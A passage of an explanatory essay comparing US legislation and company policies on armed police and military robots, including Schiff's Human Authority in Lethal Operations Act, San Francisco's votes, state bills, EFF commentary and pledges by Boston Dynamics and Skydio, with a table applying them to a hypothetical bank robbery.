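In June 2026 Senator Adam Schiff introduced the Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act, which more directly addresses who decides to use lethal force. According to *US senator introduces legislation to establish AI safeguards for Pentagon operations* (Güldoğan, 2026), it would require people in the chain of command to take responsibility for any use of lethal technology. But the bill applies to the Defense Department, so it would protect people from autonomous killing by the military but not by the police.

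The table applies the main American measures to a gun on a tracked robot in the bank:

| Measure | Status | Officer fires by remote control | Robot fires by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, first vote | Approved November 2022, reversed a week later | Allowed in a life-threatening emergency | Not addressed |
| San Francisco, second vote | Prohibition adopted December 2022 | Forbidden | Forbidden |
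| New York City bill | Proposed 2026 | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Massachusetts H.5444 | Passed the House; Senate outcome unclear | Possibly allowed in an emergency | Possibly allowed in an emergency |
| California AB 2681 | Vetoed 2024 | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Homeland Security spending clause | Enactment unclear | Not covered | Not covered |
| Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act | Introduced June 2026 | Not covered | Not covered |

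The strictest American proposals would protect the robbers and hostages from an autonomous gun, but they would also ban a careful remote-controlled shot that might save the cashier. The African Commission's wording would allow that shot. To get the same result, a city would need a rule about who decides to fire, and none of these local and state measures clearly contains one.

### Robots that become weapons later

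Guariglia wrote in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* (EFF, November 2026) that many Americans were realising they had no legal protection from armed police drones and robots. The claim is too broad for states such as Virginia, but it is fairly accurate for much of the country, especially for ground robots.

EFF had said in June that cities should not buy weaponised drones or robots, and that police should also face limits on using multi-purpose ones to cause harm. Those limits are essential, because a ban on buying armed robots would not have prevented the killing in Dallas, where police improvised with a bomb-disposal robot. *Regulating Police Robots* (2023) distinguishes between how a robot is designed, including how much it can do without human intervention, and whether police use it for first response, force, law enforcement or proactive patrols.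 A rule about the use of force would cover a robot that officers adapt in a quarter of an hour, which a rule about design can miss.

Manufacturers have set some limits of their own. Boston Dynamics, which makes the robot dog Spot, and five other companies pledged in 2022 not to weaponise their robots. Spot's terms of sale also restrict harmful uses. But a company can change its terms from one contract to the next. *A New York City Councilmember has proposed the first bill*, in the Washington Journal of Law, Technology & Arts, also pointed out that Boston Dynamics' terms did not define words such as "intimidate".

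Skydio, a major supplier of American police drones, has already moved in the other direction for military customers. Many people believed that it restricted the arming of its drones, but in 2026 its chief executive, Adam Bry, said he had "gotten some things wrong" on this issue, EFF reported. He was talking about armies, but if a company changed its policy for police customers, a city without its own law would have only its police department's rules to rely on.
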